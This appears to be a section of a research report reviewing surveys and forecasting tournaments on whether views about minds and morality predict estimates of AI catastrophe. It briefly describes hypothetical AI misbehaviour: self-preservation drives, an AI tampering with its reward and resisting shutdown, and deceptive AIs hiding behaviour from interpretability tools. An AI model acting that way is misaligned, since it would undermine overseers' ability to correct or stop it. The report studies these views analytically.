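Testing whether people's views about minds go with their views about risk requires asking the same people about both. Field's survey of 111 AI experts comes closest, but despite its title, the paper doesn't report respondents' own estimates of p(doom). Respondents rated nine statements, and the one nearest to a catastrophe estimate was "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated". Ratings of that statement partly reflect what respondents think of other people's estimates. Two people who both put the risk at 5% could answer differently, one agreeing because their colleagues say 50% and the other disagreeing because their colleagues say zero.

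### Tools and agents

The nine statements come from interviews that Vael Gates held with AI experts in 2022. Field used the language model Claude to pick out the main objections and counterarguments in 42 transcripts, then turned the nine leading ones into statements. This method would miss a view such as physicalism if that view influenced people's estimates without coming up in conversation.

The table gives the share of respondents who agreed with each statement and the average rating in each profession, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The second column is an interpretation and does not come from Field. Field defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

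| Statement (shortened) | Kind of belief | Agree | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to worry about | Forecast and priority | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Some AIs may be moral patients | Minds and morality | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | Forecast | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | Forecast | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
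| Catastrophic risks are overstated | Risk | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | Forecast | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge | Forecast | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often wastes time | Priority | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe | Risk | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

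Field concludes that experts tend to hold one of two worldviews. People who see AI as a "controllable tool" expect AIs to have no goals of their own, think we can always turn them off, consider the risks overstated and want AGI soon. People who see AI as an "uncontrollable agent" expect AIs to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and think technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. The evidence is a network of correlations in which Field linked two answers if their correlation was statistically significant and at least 0.25, so one linked answer may account for as little as 6% of the variation in the other.

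Two of the five statements in this network are judgments about risk. People who call the risks overstated are naturally less inclined to say that researchers should be concerned about them, but this doesn't explain why anyone holds either opinion. The rest of the network consists of three predictions about how AI systems will behave and a preference about when to build AGI. The predictions may well be cruxes, but a person can make any of them without a theory of what minds are.

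It's also unclear whether there are two camps. Correlated answers fit a single scale with most people near the middle just as well. Since 77% of respondents thought researchers should be concerned and 43% thought the risks were overstated, at least 20% must have agreed with both statements, which Field places in opposite worldviews.

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason for doubt. It reports the much larger University College London survey that produced the 3% figure for existential risk. Of the 4,260 researchers surveyed, about 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable and 24% disagreed. Those who agreed were more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5% against 1%) and less likely to name hype (2% against 10%). But they were also more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible, whereas in Field's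 scheme eagerness goes with a lack of worry. Both findings could be right, since the researchers who expect AGI and are eager for it may not be the ones who are worried. In that case, knowing that someone expects AGI doesn't tell you which of Field's worldviews they hold.

The difference between 5% and 1% also reflects only a weak association. The correlation between thinking AGI is inevitable and naming existential risk or alignment is about 0.1, because most people in both groups named some other worry.

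### Familiarity and profession

Field attributes much of the skepticism to experts not knowing the arguments. Field asked respondents how well they knew four AI safety terms, including "instrumental convergence" and "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI systems that become more capable than people). Those who knew instrumental convergence better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, with a correlation of -0.23. Among respondents familiar with scalable oversight, 15% thought we can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

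Lack of familiarity is only weakly correlated with lower assessments of risk, though the paper's conclusion calls the two "strongly correlated." The correlation of -0.23 accounts for about 5% of the variation. The abstract also overstates how unfamiliar the experts were. It says 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, but in the body of the paper 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well. Since 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it, the other 37% knew at least a little about it.

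Even this weak correlation is hard to interpret. Familiarity and worry could each lead to the other, as could prior thought about the subject and worry in the AI Impacts survey. Profession alone could also produce the correlation, because safety researchers learn the terms at work and took the job because they were worried.

There were very few safety researchers in the sample. Field's percentages for each profession fit a total of 86 people, which would include eight safety researchers. Every average for that group is also a whole number of sevenths, as it would be if seven of them rated the statements. Yet they differ so much from everyone else that they could account for most of the result. On the averages in the table, being a safety researcher has a correlation of about -0.43 with calling the risks overstated. If it also has a correlation of 0.5 with knowing instrumental convergence,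 which seems plausible, profession alone would produce a correlation of

$$-0.43 \times 0.5 \approx -0.21$$

between knowing the term and calling the risks overstated. That is nearly all of the -0.23 Field found. Calculating the correlation among academics alone would be a simple check, since they made up about two-thirds of the sample.

Field did run an experiment that bears on familiarity. Each respondent rated the statements again after reading one of four passages: an explanation of alignment by Stuart Russell, a warning about technology by the computer scientist Bill Joy, a vivid near-future scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a control article from a magazine that avoided AGI and existential risk. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to show that the passages had any effect.

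The experiment is weak evidence against Field's explanation. If skeptics simply hadn't heard the arguments, we might expect a good passage to move at least some of them. But a few minutes of reading teaches little about AI safety, and only 87 people continued past this stage, or about 22 for each passage. With groups that small, comparing two groups' final ratings would reliably detect only a difference of about one point on the five-point scale, though comparing each person's ratings before and after is more sensitive.

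### The question about moral patients

The survey's closest statement to functionalism is that some AIs may be moral patients. Field reports that support for it was similar across professions and correlated only minimally with other beliefs. If so, experts who agree with it are not much more likely than others to take catastrophe seriously.

Safety researchers averaged a full point above academics, which doesn't match the claim of similar support. But in a group of seven, one respondent switching from 5 to 1 would lower the average by 0.57. The gap is about two standard errors, so it could be real or could come from who happened to reply.

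"Minimally" is also consistent with a modest link. Even if the correlation among the 111 respondents were exactly zero, the true correlation among similar experts could plausibly be anywhere from about -0.19 to 0.19.

The statement is also a rough measure of functionalism. Agreeing with it only requires thinking that "some AIs", now or at any time in the future, "may" be moral patients. Someone who shares Searle's view could agree, since engineers might one day build a machine with the causal powers of a brain. A functionalist could disagree because they expect companies to avoid building anything that can suffer. Suppose agreement with the statement has a correlation of 0.5 with functionalism, and functionalism has a correlation of 0.2 with judgments about risk. If agreement is related to those judgments only through functionalism, the correlation between them would be just 0.1, which Field's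 survey would probably not detect.

If the link were strong, say a correlation of 0.6 between functionalism and judgments about risk, the same reasoning would give 0.3 for the statement, and Field would probably have noticed that. So the survey is some evidence that views about machine minds are not a main source of disagreement about risk, but it can't distinguish a small effect from none.

### Would a conscious AI be more dangerous?

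Another approach is to ask researchers whether they think consciousness matters for risk. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports a May 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers about AI systems that have experiences such as seeing or feeling pain. The invitations said only that the survey was about AI, which should have limited self-selection by people with strong views on consciousness. The median estimates were a 1% chance that such systems already existed, 25% that they would exist by 2034 and 70% by 2100.

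About 46% of the researchers agreed that AI systems with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than those without, and 25% disagreed. Among 825 American adults surveyed, 59% agreed and 14% disagreed. So the idea that danger depends partly on consciousness is common even among people who publish at leading AI conferences, though Russell and others consider it a mistake.

These answers show what researchers believe about the link. The paper reports no catastrophe estimates, so we can't tell from it whether researchers who expect conscious AI give higher ones. The regressions it mentions predicted people's answers from their age, gender, AI use, political views and religiosity.

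The disagreement does suggest why a link might be hard to find. Suppose that among the 46%, expecting conscious AI has a correlation of 0.3 with a person's catastrophe estimate. Suppose it has a correlation of -0.3 among the 25%, who might think that a machine with feelings would have some sympathy for us, and no correlation among everyone else. If the groups are otherwise alike, the correlation for all the researchers together would be

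$$0.46 \times 0.3 - 0.25 \times 0.3 \approx 0.06$$

If some researchers think consciousness would make AI more dangerous and others think it would make AI less dangerous, the opposite effects could mostly cancel out, and a survey would need about 2,000 people to detect the remaining correlation reliably. Views about consciousness would matter moderately to most researchers' estimates, but anyone who looked only at the overall correlation would probably conclude that they don't matter. Asking respondents which effect they expect, and analyzing the groups separately, would avoid this mistake.

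Dreksler and colleagues also asked which abilities require subjective experience. Most of the public thought an AI would need subjective experience to work as a therapist or a judge, or to write complex books. There was no ability on the list that a majority of the AI researchers thought required it. So most of the researchers couldn't consistently argue that AI will fall short at these tasks because it may not be conscious.

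### When a catastrophe estimate changes the forecast about minds

In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) asked 67 people how likely it is that a computer system capable of subjective experience is possible in principle. The respondents included specialists in digital minds, AI researchers, philosophers and professional forecasters. The median answer was 90% and the most common was 100%. Many of those who thought it possible argued that what seems special about the brain is its functional organization, and that a machine could be organized in the same way. Some of the skeptics thought computational functionalism was probably false.

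This is nearly a question about functionalism, and respondents gave a probability instead of agreeing or disagreeing. But the survey was about the future of digital minds, and Caviola and Saad report no link between these answers and p(doom). The sample was also poorly suited to finding one. Caviola and Saad think it probably overrepresented people who consider digital minds likely or important, and when nearly everyone gives a high answer, a correlation with p(doom) is hard to detect.

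Forecasts of conscious AI have another problem as a stand-in for functionalism, because they also depend on how likely the forecaster thinks a catastrophe is. When Caviola and Saad asked when digital minds would arrive, the barrier that respondents raised most often by far in their written reasons was a catastrophe that happens first. Two functionalists might both give an 80% chance of digital minds by 2100 if civilization survives. If one gives a 10% chance that a catastrophe prevents digital minds and the other gives 50%, their overall forecasts are 72% and 40%. The second then looks more skeptical about machine minds, although the two disagree only about catastrophe.

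Across many people, this would lower the correlation between expecting conscious AI and p(doom), and it could hide a real tendency for functionalists to be more worried. The problem affects Dreksler and colleagues' questions about dates and about whether conscious AI will ever exist, but not the question about possibility in principle, because a catastrophe can't make something impossible in principle.

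Estimates also varied by profession. The median estimate of the chance of digital minds by 2040 was 50% among specialists in AI research and policy, about the same among digital-minds researchers, 35% among philosophers and other academics, and 15% among the seven professional forecasters. Seven people are too few to generalize from, but forecasters might give lower probabilities for most dramatic events, including both digital minds and catastrophes. A survey that combined them with AI researchers could then find a positive correlation between the two estimates that came from differences in standards of evidence rather than from functionalism.

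Caviola and Saad's respondents also disagreed about what digital minds would mean for safety. Some thought digital minds would be easier to align because they might have more human-like values and motives. Others pointed out that protecting their welfare could rule out safety methods such as monitoring and shutdown. The median rating of how safety and welfare efforts affect each other was 4, the midpoint of a scale from 1 (they mostly conflict) to 7 (they mostly help each other).

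### Expecting smart machines to be good

Moral realism appears in these surveys even less often than functionalism, but Myers and Everett tested an idea that often accompanies it, that greater intelligence brings better motives. They ran nine experiments with 3,895 people, mainly from the British public. In one, some participants read about an AI called OmegaAI that went from very low to superhuman intelligence after a breakthrough in machine learning. Others read about a man called Tom who took a pill with the same effect.

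Myers and Everett told these participants that "intelligence" meant only the ability to achieve goals, a definition close to Bostrom's. Participants still expected the smarter OmegaAI to care more about avoiding harm, helping others and being fair. Their ratings of its moral motivation rose by about one standard deviation, roughly twice the increase for Tom. Most had presumably never heard of the orthogonality thesis, but on average they expected intelligence and good motives to go together, especially in machines.

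Depending on the experiment, making the AI smarter raised its perceived danger, lowered it or had no significant effect. Participants may have thought that a smarter machine would mean well but could do more harm if it didn't.

In the final experiment, with 365 people, participants who expected intelligence to do more to improve an agent's moral motivation tended to expect a smaller increase in danger. This is the direction the argument from moral realism predicts, and the result is the closest these surveys come to measuring a link between the argument's premise 3 (that knowing the moral facts would motivate a machine) and a judgment about risk.

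This result is fragile, though. It was only just statistically significant (p = 0.038), and it appeared only when the analysis also included expected changes in moral competence, such as understanding moral norms. The participants weren't researchers, and half of them were thinking about Tom. They rated how dangerous one imaginary agent would be, which is very different from estimating the probability of human extinction. Expecting a smart machine to be good also doesn't make someone a moral realist. Myers and Everett report no measure of moral realism, and a participant could reasonably expect better behavior because today's developers put a lot of work into training their models to behave well.

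AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* describes the moral outlook of about 125 alignment researchers and about 250 members of the effective altruism (EA) movement, which tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible. Both groups placed little value on tradition. The alignment researchers valued compassion less than the effective altruists did and leaned more toward liberty.

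These findings are about what people value, not whether moral facts exist. Two equally compassionate researchers can disagree about whether anything, even cruelty, is objectively wrong.

AE Studio also measured personality, and both groups scored higher on neuroticism than the general population. AE Studio suggests that sensitivity to negative emotion may help draw people to these causes. Even if it does, the more anxious alignment researchers might still be no more pessimistic than their calmer colleagues. None of AE Studio's seven main findings connects personality or moral values to a catastrophe estimate. On the most closely related questions, most researchers doubted that alignment research is on track, and about two-thirds supported pausing or slowing AI development. AE Studio has published the anonymized answers, so anyone could check whether values or personality predict these opinions.

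### Readers, forecasters and online polls

Some surveys of the wider public interested in AI are much larger. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Survey Results 2025* (2025) covers 5,975 readers of Scott Alexander's blog, about 5,500 of whom agreed to make their answers public. Alexander's highlights cover subjects such as crime, architecture and long COVID, not metaphysics or AI risk. The readers aren't a sample of AI researchers, and a link between their metaphysical views and their estimates of AI risk might only reflect what they pick up from reading the same blog.

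*Survey Results Pt. 4* describes a smaller survey of roughly 150 users of Manifold, a website where people bet on predictions. It comes closer to addressing this report's question because it included both several questions modeled on the PhilPapers survey and one about how serious the AI alignment problem is. More users accepted relativism than objective morality, whereas most philosophers lean toward moral realism.

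The Manifold users answered the alignment question in their own words. One put the chance that everyone dies at 90%, another put p(doom) at about 15%, and another expected no rogue superhuman intelligence within 100 years. One thought an AI that became sentient would probably be aligned by default, because life created by humans would be human-like. That answer connects a view about minds to a view about risk, but the post includes no analysis of whether such connections were common. Someone with the individual answers could roughly rate how concerned each user was and compare moral realists with relativists.

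CaML (Compassion Aligned Machine Learning), a group that wants AI systems to show compassion to all sentient beings, polled a panel of 14 researchers and then users of an effective altruism forum. The statements included "Current AIs are capable of suffering" and one about whether deceptive AIs could hide unwanted behavior from tools that examine their inner workings. CaML published the average and spread for each statement, but no correlations between answers to different statements. A commenter pointed out that about five of the 14 panelists worked mainly on animal welfare or digital sentience, so the panel was hardly typical of alignment researchers.

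No published study appears to correlate people's answers to PhilPapers-type questions with their estimates of catastrophe, among AI researchers or anyone else.

### How many people a proper test would need

A study's power is the chance that it will find a statistically significant correlation if a real one of a given size exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. With the usual 5% threshold for significance, the number of people required to detect a correlation r is approximately

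$$n = 3 + \left(\frac{1.96 + 0.84}{\operatorname{artanh}(r)}\right)^2$$

The 1.96 comes from the significance threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Artanh barely changes small correlations (artanh 0.2 is about 0.203), so halving the correlation roughly quadruples the number of people needed. Detecting a correlation of 0.2 takes about 194 people, and 0.1 takes about 780.

The table applies the formula in reverse, and assumes that everyone answered both of the questions being compared.

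| Survey | People | Smallest correlation detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| CaML's panel | 14 | 0.69 |
| Caviola and Saad | 67 | 0.34 |
| Field | 111 | 0.26 |
| AE Studio (alignment researchers) | about 125 | 0.25 |
| *Survey Results Pt. 4* | about 150 | 0.23 |
| Dreksler and colleagues | 582 | 0.12 |
| O'Donovan and colleagues | 4,260 | 0.04 |
| Astral Codex Ten (public answers) | about 5,500 | 0.04 |

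Correlations between philosophers' views and their other traits were often only about 0.2, and Field's survey would miss a correlation of that size about 44% of the time.

These sample sizes are minimums, because unstable answers weaken correlations. If answers about catastrophe are as unstable as in the earlier example of two wordings, a true correlation of 0.2 shrinks to about 0.14, and detecting it takes about 390 people instead of 194. Adjusting for confounders can raise the required sample size further. If half of a correlation of 0.2 comes from profession, detecting the remaining 0.1 takes about 780 people.

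Familiarity is harder to adjust for than profession. If a philosophical interest in minds leads people to read about AI risk, and the reading worries them, then familiarity is part of how the metaphysical view affects the estimate, and adjusting for it would hide that effect. But if working in AI safety leads people to both the reading and the philosophy, failing to adjust would make the metaphysical view seem to affect the estimate when it doesn't. A survey taken at one time can't distinguish these cases, though asking people whether the philosophy, the reading or the safety work came first would help a little.

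An experiment could avoid the problem by using Field's design with different passages. A random half of the respondents would read an argument for functionalism, the other half would read an argument against it, and everyone would then estimate the chance of catastrophe. But one short passage might not change anyone's view of the mind, and Field's passages barely changed opinions even on their own subject.

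A correlational study, at least, would be fairly easy to run. Dreksler and colleagues got a 6.2% response rate. At that rate, 780 answers would require about 12,600 delivered invitations, and 390 about 6,300. Their survey reached 9,407 researchers and already asked about conscious AI. If it had also asked about the probability of catastrophe, it could have detected a correlation as small as 0.12.

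## The 2022 forecasting tournament and its written rationales

Most surveys of AI risk collect estimates but little of the reasoning behind them. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, participants gave estimates, explained them in writing and tried to persuade one another. If views about minds, morality or intelligence influenced those estimates, the written explanations might show some of that influence.

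### How the tournament worked

The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters (generalists with a record of accurate short-range forecasts) and 80 experts in fields relevant to existential risk. Over four stages, they made individual forecasts and then refined them in teams. The call for participants, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament* (2022), described teams that would combine superforecasters with experts and write explanations meant to persuade others. Each team wrote a "rationale" summarizing its members' main arguments.

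The organizers couldn't wait for outcomes after 2030 before rewarding people, so they used reciprocal scoring for those forecasts. Participants gave their own forecast and also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say, scoring higher the closer those predictions were to the actual answers of each group. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, had found that forecasters using this method were as accurate as forecasters rewarded for predicting real outcomes. A participant's own forecast didn't affect the reciprocal score, so an unusual one wasn't penalized. But the organizers also gave prizes for good rationales, and a sensible way to win one was to use arguments that other people already took seriously.

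### The estimates

Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute, gives the median estimates in the table. "Catastrophe" means that AI causes the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and "extinction" includes any outcome that leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive. The experts are the 29 or 30 AI specialists who answered.

| AI causes | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
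| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

Neither question covers a future in which most people survive but permanently lose control to AI, so someone who expects that future could still give a very low number here. The AI Impacts questions about extinction or disempowerment do cover it.

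The medians also leave out most of the disagreement. Among the superforecasters, the highest estimated probability of extinction by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero estimate, and some superforecasters answered exactly zero. Apart from two much lower answers, the AI experts' estimates ranged from roughly 1 in 1,000 to near certainty. Having expertise in AI can't explain that range, because everyone in the group had it.

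Some of the spread in the superforecasters' estimates is probably noise. Avital Morris, also writing with the institute, points out that people tend to treat tiny probabilities as zero until someone asks them to think about the event, and then overestimate them. Two forecasters who write 0.001% and 0.000001% may not hold very different views. In the experiment from the same project, a change of wording moved college graduates' estimates by nearly six orders of magnitude.

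### The reasons in the rationales

Hadshar's post on AI risk sorts the teams' arguments by topic and quotes nine teams in its footnotes. Teams with lower forecasts doubted that current methods would lead to AGI and noted that enthusiasts had predicted it too early in the past. They also thought killing nearly everyone would be extremely difficult, and one team pointed out that two million people live in the Sahara. Others expected governments to fight back, regulators to step in, and militaries to keep AI away from nuclear weapons.

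The teams supported higher forecasts by citing the speed of recent progress and the possibility that AI would rapidly improve itself. They listed ways it could kill people, including engineered pathogens, nuclear war and control of supply chains. They expected people to hand over critical systems to AI for efficiency, and worried that a single careless developer might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

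The forecasts allow a rough check of how much two of these disagreements matter. The experts' median is about eight times the superforecasters' for extinction, and still between five and six times theirs for catastrophe, which requires killing only a tenth of humanity. The groups should nearly agree about catastrophe if their dispute were mainly about hunting down the last survivors on remote islands.

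Timelines also explain only part of the gap. In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100, assuming AGI arrives by 2070. The median was 1% for superforecasters and 6% for experts. In the tournament, the same people's median estimates for AI-caused extinction had been 0.225% and 2%. Assuming AGI reduced the gap from about ninefold to sixfold. The gap fell to threefold when participants instead assumed economic growth of more than 15% in a single year, perhaps because that condition leaves less room to disagree about how powerful the AI is.

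The remaining disagreement could come from differing views about alignment, human institutions or the nature of machines, but very little in the published rationales concerns the nature of machines. The 37 footnotes of quotations in the post on risk contain one mention of consciousness and none of moral truth. The mention comes from Team 343, which noted that GPT-3 had gained abilities nobody programmed into it and expected further scaling to bring "general intelligence and what we would consider consciousness." The team's argument relies on the trend in abilities, so it would be the same without the reference to consciousness.

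Two other remarks come close to a theory of mind or intelligence. Some members of team 341 thought AI development required a better understanding of human mental processes. Team 343 doubted that an AI could easily create a new pathogen, because this takes laboratory experiments and new knowledge, which the team distinguished from intelligence. This objection resembles Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that intelligence doesn't automatically bring power. Both remarks are about what engineers or machines would have to do first, and a physicalist or a dualist could make either.

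The most openly metaphysical reason comes from team 336, which Hadshar quotes in a companion post on timelines. The team suggested that we might live in a simulation set up by an AI, which might want to stop us from building "full" AI. This is one of the possibilities the Phi/AI essay recommended considering. The team called the argument indirect, and it would matter much only to a forecaster with a high credence in such a simulation.

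The teams discussed what an AI would want. Team 337 doubted that all AIs would have ill intent and thought AIs would be more likely to control people than destroy them, because people could be useful. By contrast, team 341 described an AI that tampers with its own reward and then has to prevent anyone from switching it off, and team 338 imagined one that removes oxygen from the atmosphere to stop metals from corroding. None of these arguments about incentives depends on whether the AI feels anything.

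Some of the rationales assume the orthogonality thesis without mentioning it. For example, a machine that could strip the atmosphere of oxygen to protect metal would be extremely capable but have a strange goal. But an unstated assumption can explain a disagreement only if one side rejects it, and at least some skeptics accepted this one. Team 339, which argued against extinction, granted that a paperclip maximizer was possible but replied that it wouldn't bother searching every small island for people. No quoted forecaster argued that such a machine would be too intelligent to want paperclips.

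### Whether the reasons produced the numbers

A team rationale summarizes what several people said, so it can't show which argument led which person to which estimate. It may also omit reasons that someone relied on. In a comment under Hadshar's post, one participant recalled a teammate who said an existential catastrophe couldn't happen unless God decided to end the world. That metaphysical view has an obvious effect on the estimate, but it isn't among the quotations from the teams. In a tournament with prizes for persuasion, people may well leave out reasons that they don't expect strangers to share.

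Some forecasts may have had little to do with anyone's argument. By one commenter's count, the background material included seven earlier estimates of AI risk, four of which were exactly 5%. One participant suspected that many people had treated the philosopher Toby Ord's 10% estimate as the extreme "doomer" position and didn't want to exceed it. Another recalled that about an eighth of their group had copied a published breakdown of the risk and filled in their own probabilities.

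Karger and colleagues (2023) found in *Forecasting existential risks* that participants' estimates converged very little after months of debate and millions of words. If the written arguments had produced the estimates, good replies should have changed some of them. In the journal version, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest that participants were looking for evidence that confirmed what they already thought. The people most convinced of the danger from AI made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and they overestimated how worried other people were about the long run.

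The lack of movement may have more mundane explanations. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023), participants described hastily written notes and waiting a week or more for a reply, by which time they had forgotten their own reasoning. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. An argument could still have been the real reason for its author's estimate even if hardly anyone read it carefully.

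In one exchange, Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, changed another participant's mind about what machines can do. The participant thought there was a deep mystery about how an AI could understand causality. McCluskey pointed him to the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and the participant came to think the problem might be solvable. His original doubt could be mistaken for a metaphysical view about intelligence, but he treated it as a technical problem and revised it when he learned of a possible solution.

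McCluskey had less success with superforecasters who saw recent progress as the same sort of hype that had led to earlier disappointments. Team 341 described the same disagreement about timelines, where the main difference seemed to be between forecasters who projected from the past few years and those who looked back over about 75 years of overoptimistic predictions about AI. Both groups had the same facts but disagreed about which were the right guide to the future. This difference in standards of evidence is the clearest explanation any team gave for a gap between estimates.

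Participants who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher ones for biological risks and nuclear weapons, according to the institute's announcement. A belief about whether machines can have goals is no reason to worry more about nuclear war, so the pattern points to a broader difference between participants. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger suggests that people may differ in how fragile or resilient they think the world is. A general tendency to give large probabilities to unprecedented events would produce the same pattern.

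General outlook can't fully explain the gap between the experts and the superforecasters, because they differed most on AI and least on nuclear war. Something specific to AI divided them, though not necessarily a theory of mind. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and effective altruists had been discussing AI risk for years.

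### How the short-range forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) gives the probability each group had assigned to the outcome on each of four measures of AI progress.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
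| Score reached on MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. Yet the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, partly because both overestimated progress in green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, whereas the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. The superforecasters expected less change, which made them more accurate on hydrogen but less accurate on AI. For the same reason, predicting no change did at least as well as the typical participant. That rule works well for quantities that change slowly,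 but it doesn't help identify which ones will continue to do so.

Once real outcomes were available, the skeptics had no clear advantage in accuracy. The correlations between accuracy on these questions and estimates of long-term risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Reciprocal scores had seemed to favor the skeptics, because participants who were better at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of extinction. The five AI experts in the top fifth on this measure gave a median estimate of 0.24%, compared with 3% for all the AI experts. But superforecasters did better on this measure mainly because they were good at predicting other superforecasters, a small group who often discuss forecasts with each other.

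The scored questions also covered renewable energy, carbon capture and weapons, which weakens the evidence from the lack of correlation. Someone who understood AI progress well but knew little about hydrogen would get a mediocre score. Still, Morris reports that experts and superforecasters agreed on many of the short-range questions while disagreeing strongly about existential risk. Much of their disagreement must therefore concern what happens later, when AI is far more capable. Views about the nature of minds or intelligence might affect forecasts for that period, but so might views about governments, and the short-range questions can't distinguish between these influences.

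Forecasters who were wrong about AI progress may not change their long-range estimates much. The institute contacted a few participants again in May 2023, after GPT-4's release, and according to the blog Astral Codex Ten, most didn't want to change their forecasts.

### A larger panel

The institute's later project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), has repeatedly collected forecasts and written rationales since 2025. The panel has more than 330 experts and 60 superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) analyzed 1.7 million words of rationales to find out why some people expect fast AI progress and others slow. The pace of progress bears on catastrophe estimates mainly through the chance of a technical plateau.

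Murphy and colleagues also found that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts and about half from each expert's own uncertainty. Differences in experts' views, including their metaphysical views, can account only for the variation between experts.

LEAP's answers about scenarios of AI progress would also be hard to match with respondents' beliefs. The question asked respondents to predict the panel's opinion, but many probably thought it asked how likely each scenario was, as the blogger titotal points out in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. An expert who privately expected rapid progress could have answered correctly with a low number. The institute has since corrected its description of the results.

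The panel could still provide the missing test of whether experts' metaphysical views predict their catastrophe estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a 2026 survey of the panel that repeated a question from the first wave and asked about AI's overall effect on society. If all 330 experts also answered a few of the PhilPapers questions and gave a catastrophe estimate, there would be an 80% chance of detecting a correlation as small as 0.15.

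## What public debates, interviews and individual cases show

The tournament's participants wrote brief notes, often in a hurry. A podcast guest may talk for three hours, and the host can ask what they think a mind is. If people's estimates depend on their metaphysical views, those views should be more likely to come up in long conversations than in brief notes.

### Arguments from a podcast

In *Why They Disagree*, Nghi Truong, Phanish Puranam and Özgecan Koçak used language models to analyze what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI. The original version, from December 2025, covered 463 transcripts. A revision from September 2026 added later episodes.

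In the original version, GPT-4.1 divided the transcripts by topic. DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet then separately summarized each guest's opinions and broke them down into conclusions and premises, and GPT-4.1 merged their results. The models labeled each premise as a fact, forecast, causal claim, definition or value judgment, and added unstated premises that an argument seemed to need. They then paired optimistic arguments with pessimistic ones and looked for the "root" of each disagreement, the earliest conflict that didn't depend on another.

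LeCun and Yampolskiy's disagreement stemmed from their different views on whether anyone can control advanced AI. According to the models' paraphrases, LeCun thinks engineers can control an AI's behavior through its design, while Yampolskiy thinks controlling superintelligence is fundamentally impossible.

The table shows the kinds of premises at the root of disagreements about existential risk. The last column gives the share each kind would have if every premise were equally likely to be a root.

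| Kind of premise | Original version | Revision | Expected (revision) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 37% | 40% | 29% |
| Forecast | 27% | 26% | 11% |
| Factual | 19% | 19% | 39% |
| Definitional | 17% | 4% | 5% |
| Moral or evaluative | 1% | 11% | 17% |

Truong and colleagues conclude that people disagree about existential risk mainly because they have different beliefs about causes, not different values. The shares for causal premises and forecasts hardly changed in the revision, which supports this. But the share for values rose from 1% to 11% and the share for definitions fell from 17% to 4%, which are large changes for a study of mostly the same conversations. The drop in definitions matters here because a dispute about what intelligence is would probably count as definitional, and it's unclear whether to trust the 17% or the 4%.

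To check the original method, Truong and colleagues measured how often the three models agreed, which was at least 75% of the time on every task. This is only moderately reassuring, since models that learned from similar text may make the same mistakes. The revision's 7,477 pairs also come from only 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions, so one guest's unusual premise can affect dozens of pairs. When Truong and colleagues allowed for this, causal premises were still at the root more often than expected, by between 6 and 17 percentage points.

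Moral realism could still matter despite the low share for values. "Human extinction is bad" is a value judgment, and guests on both sides accept it so readily that they seldom say it. In the original version, the models had to supply more than 90% of the moral premises themselves. Moral realism is a claim about whether such judgments can be objectively true, and the models would probably have labeled it a fact or a definition. None of the five labels is specific to metaphysical views, so "the mind is physical" would get the same label as an unemployment statistic.

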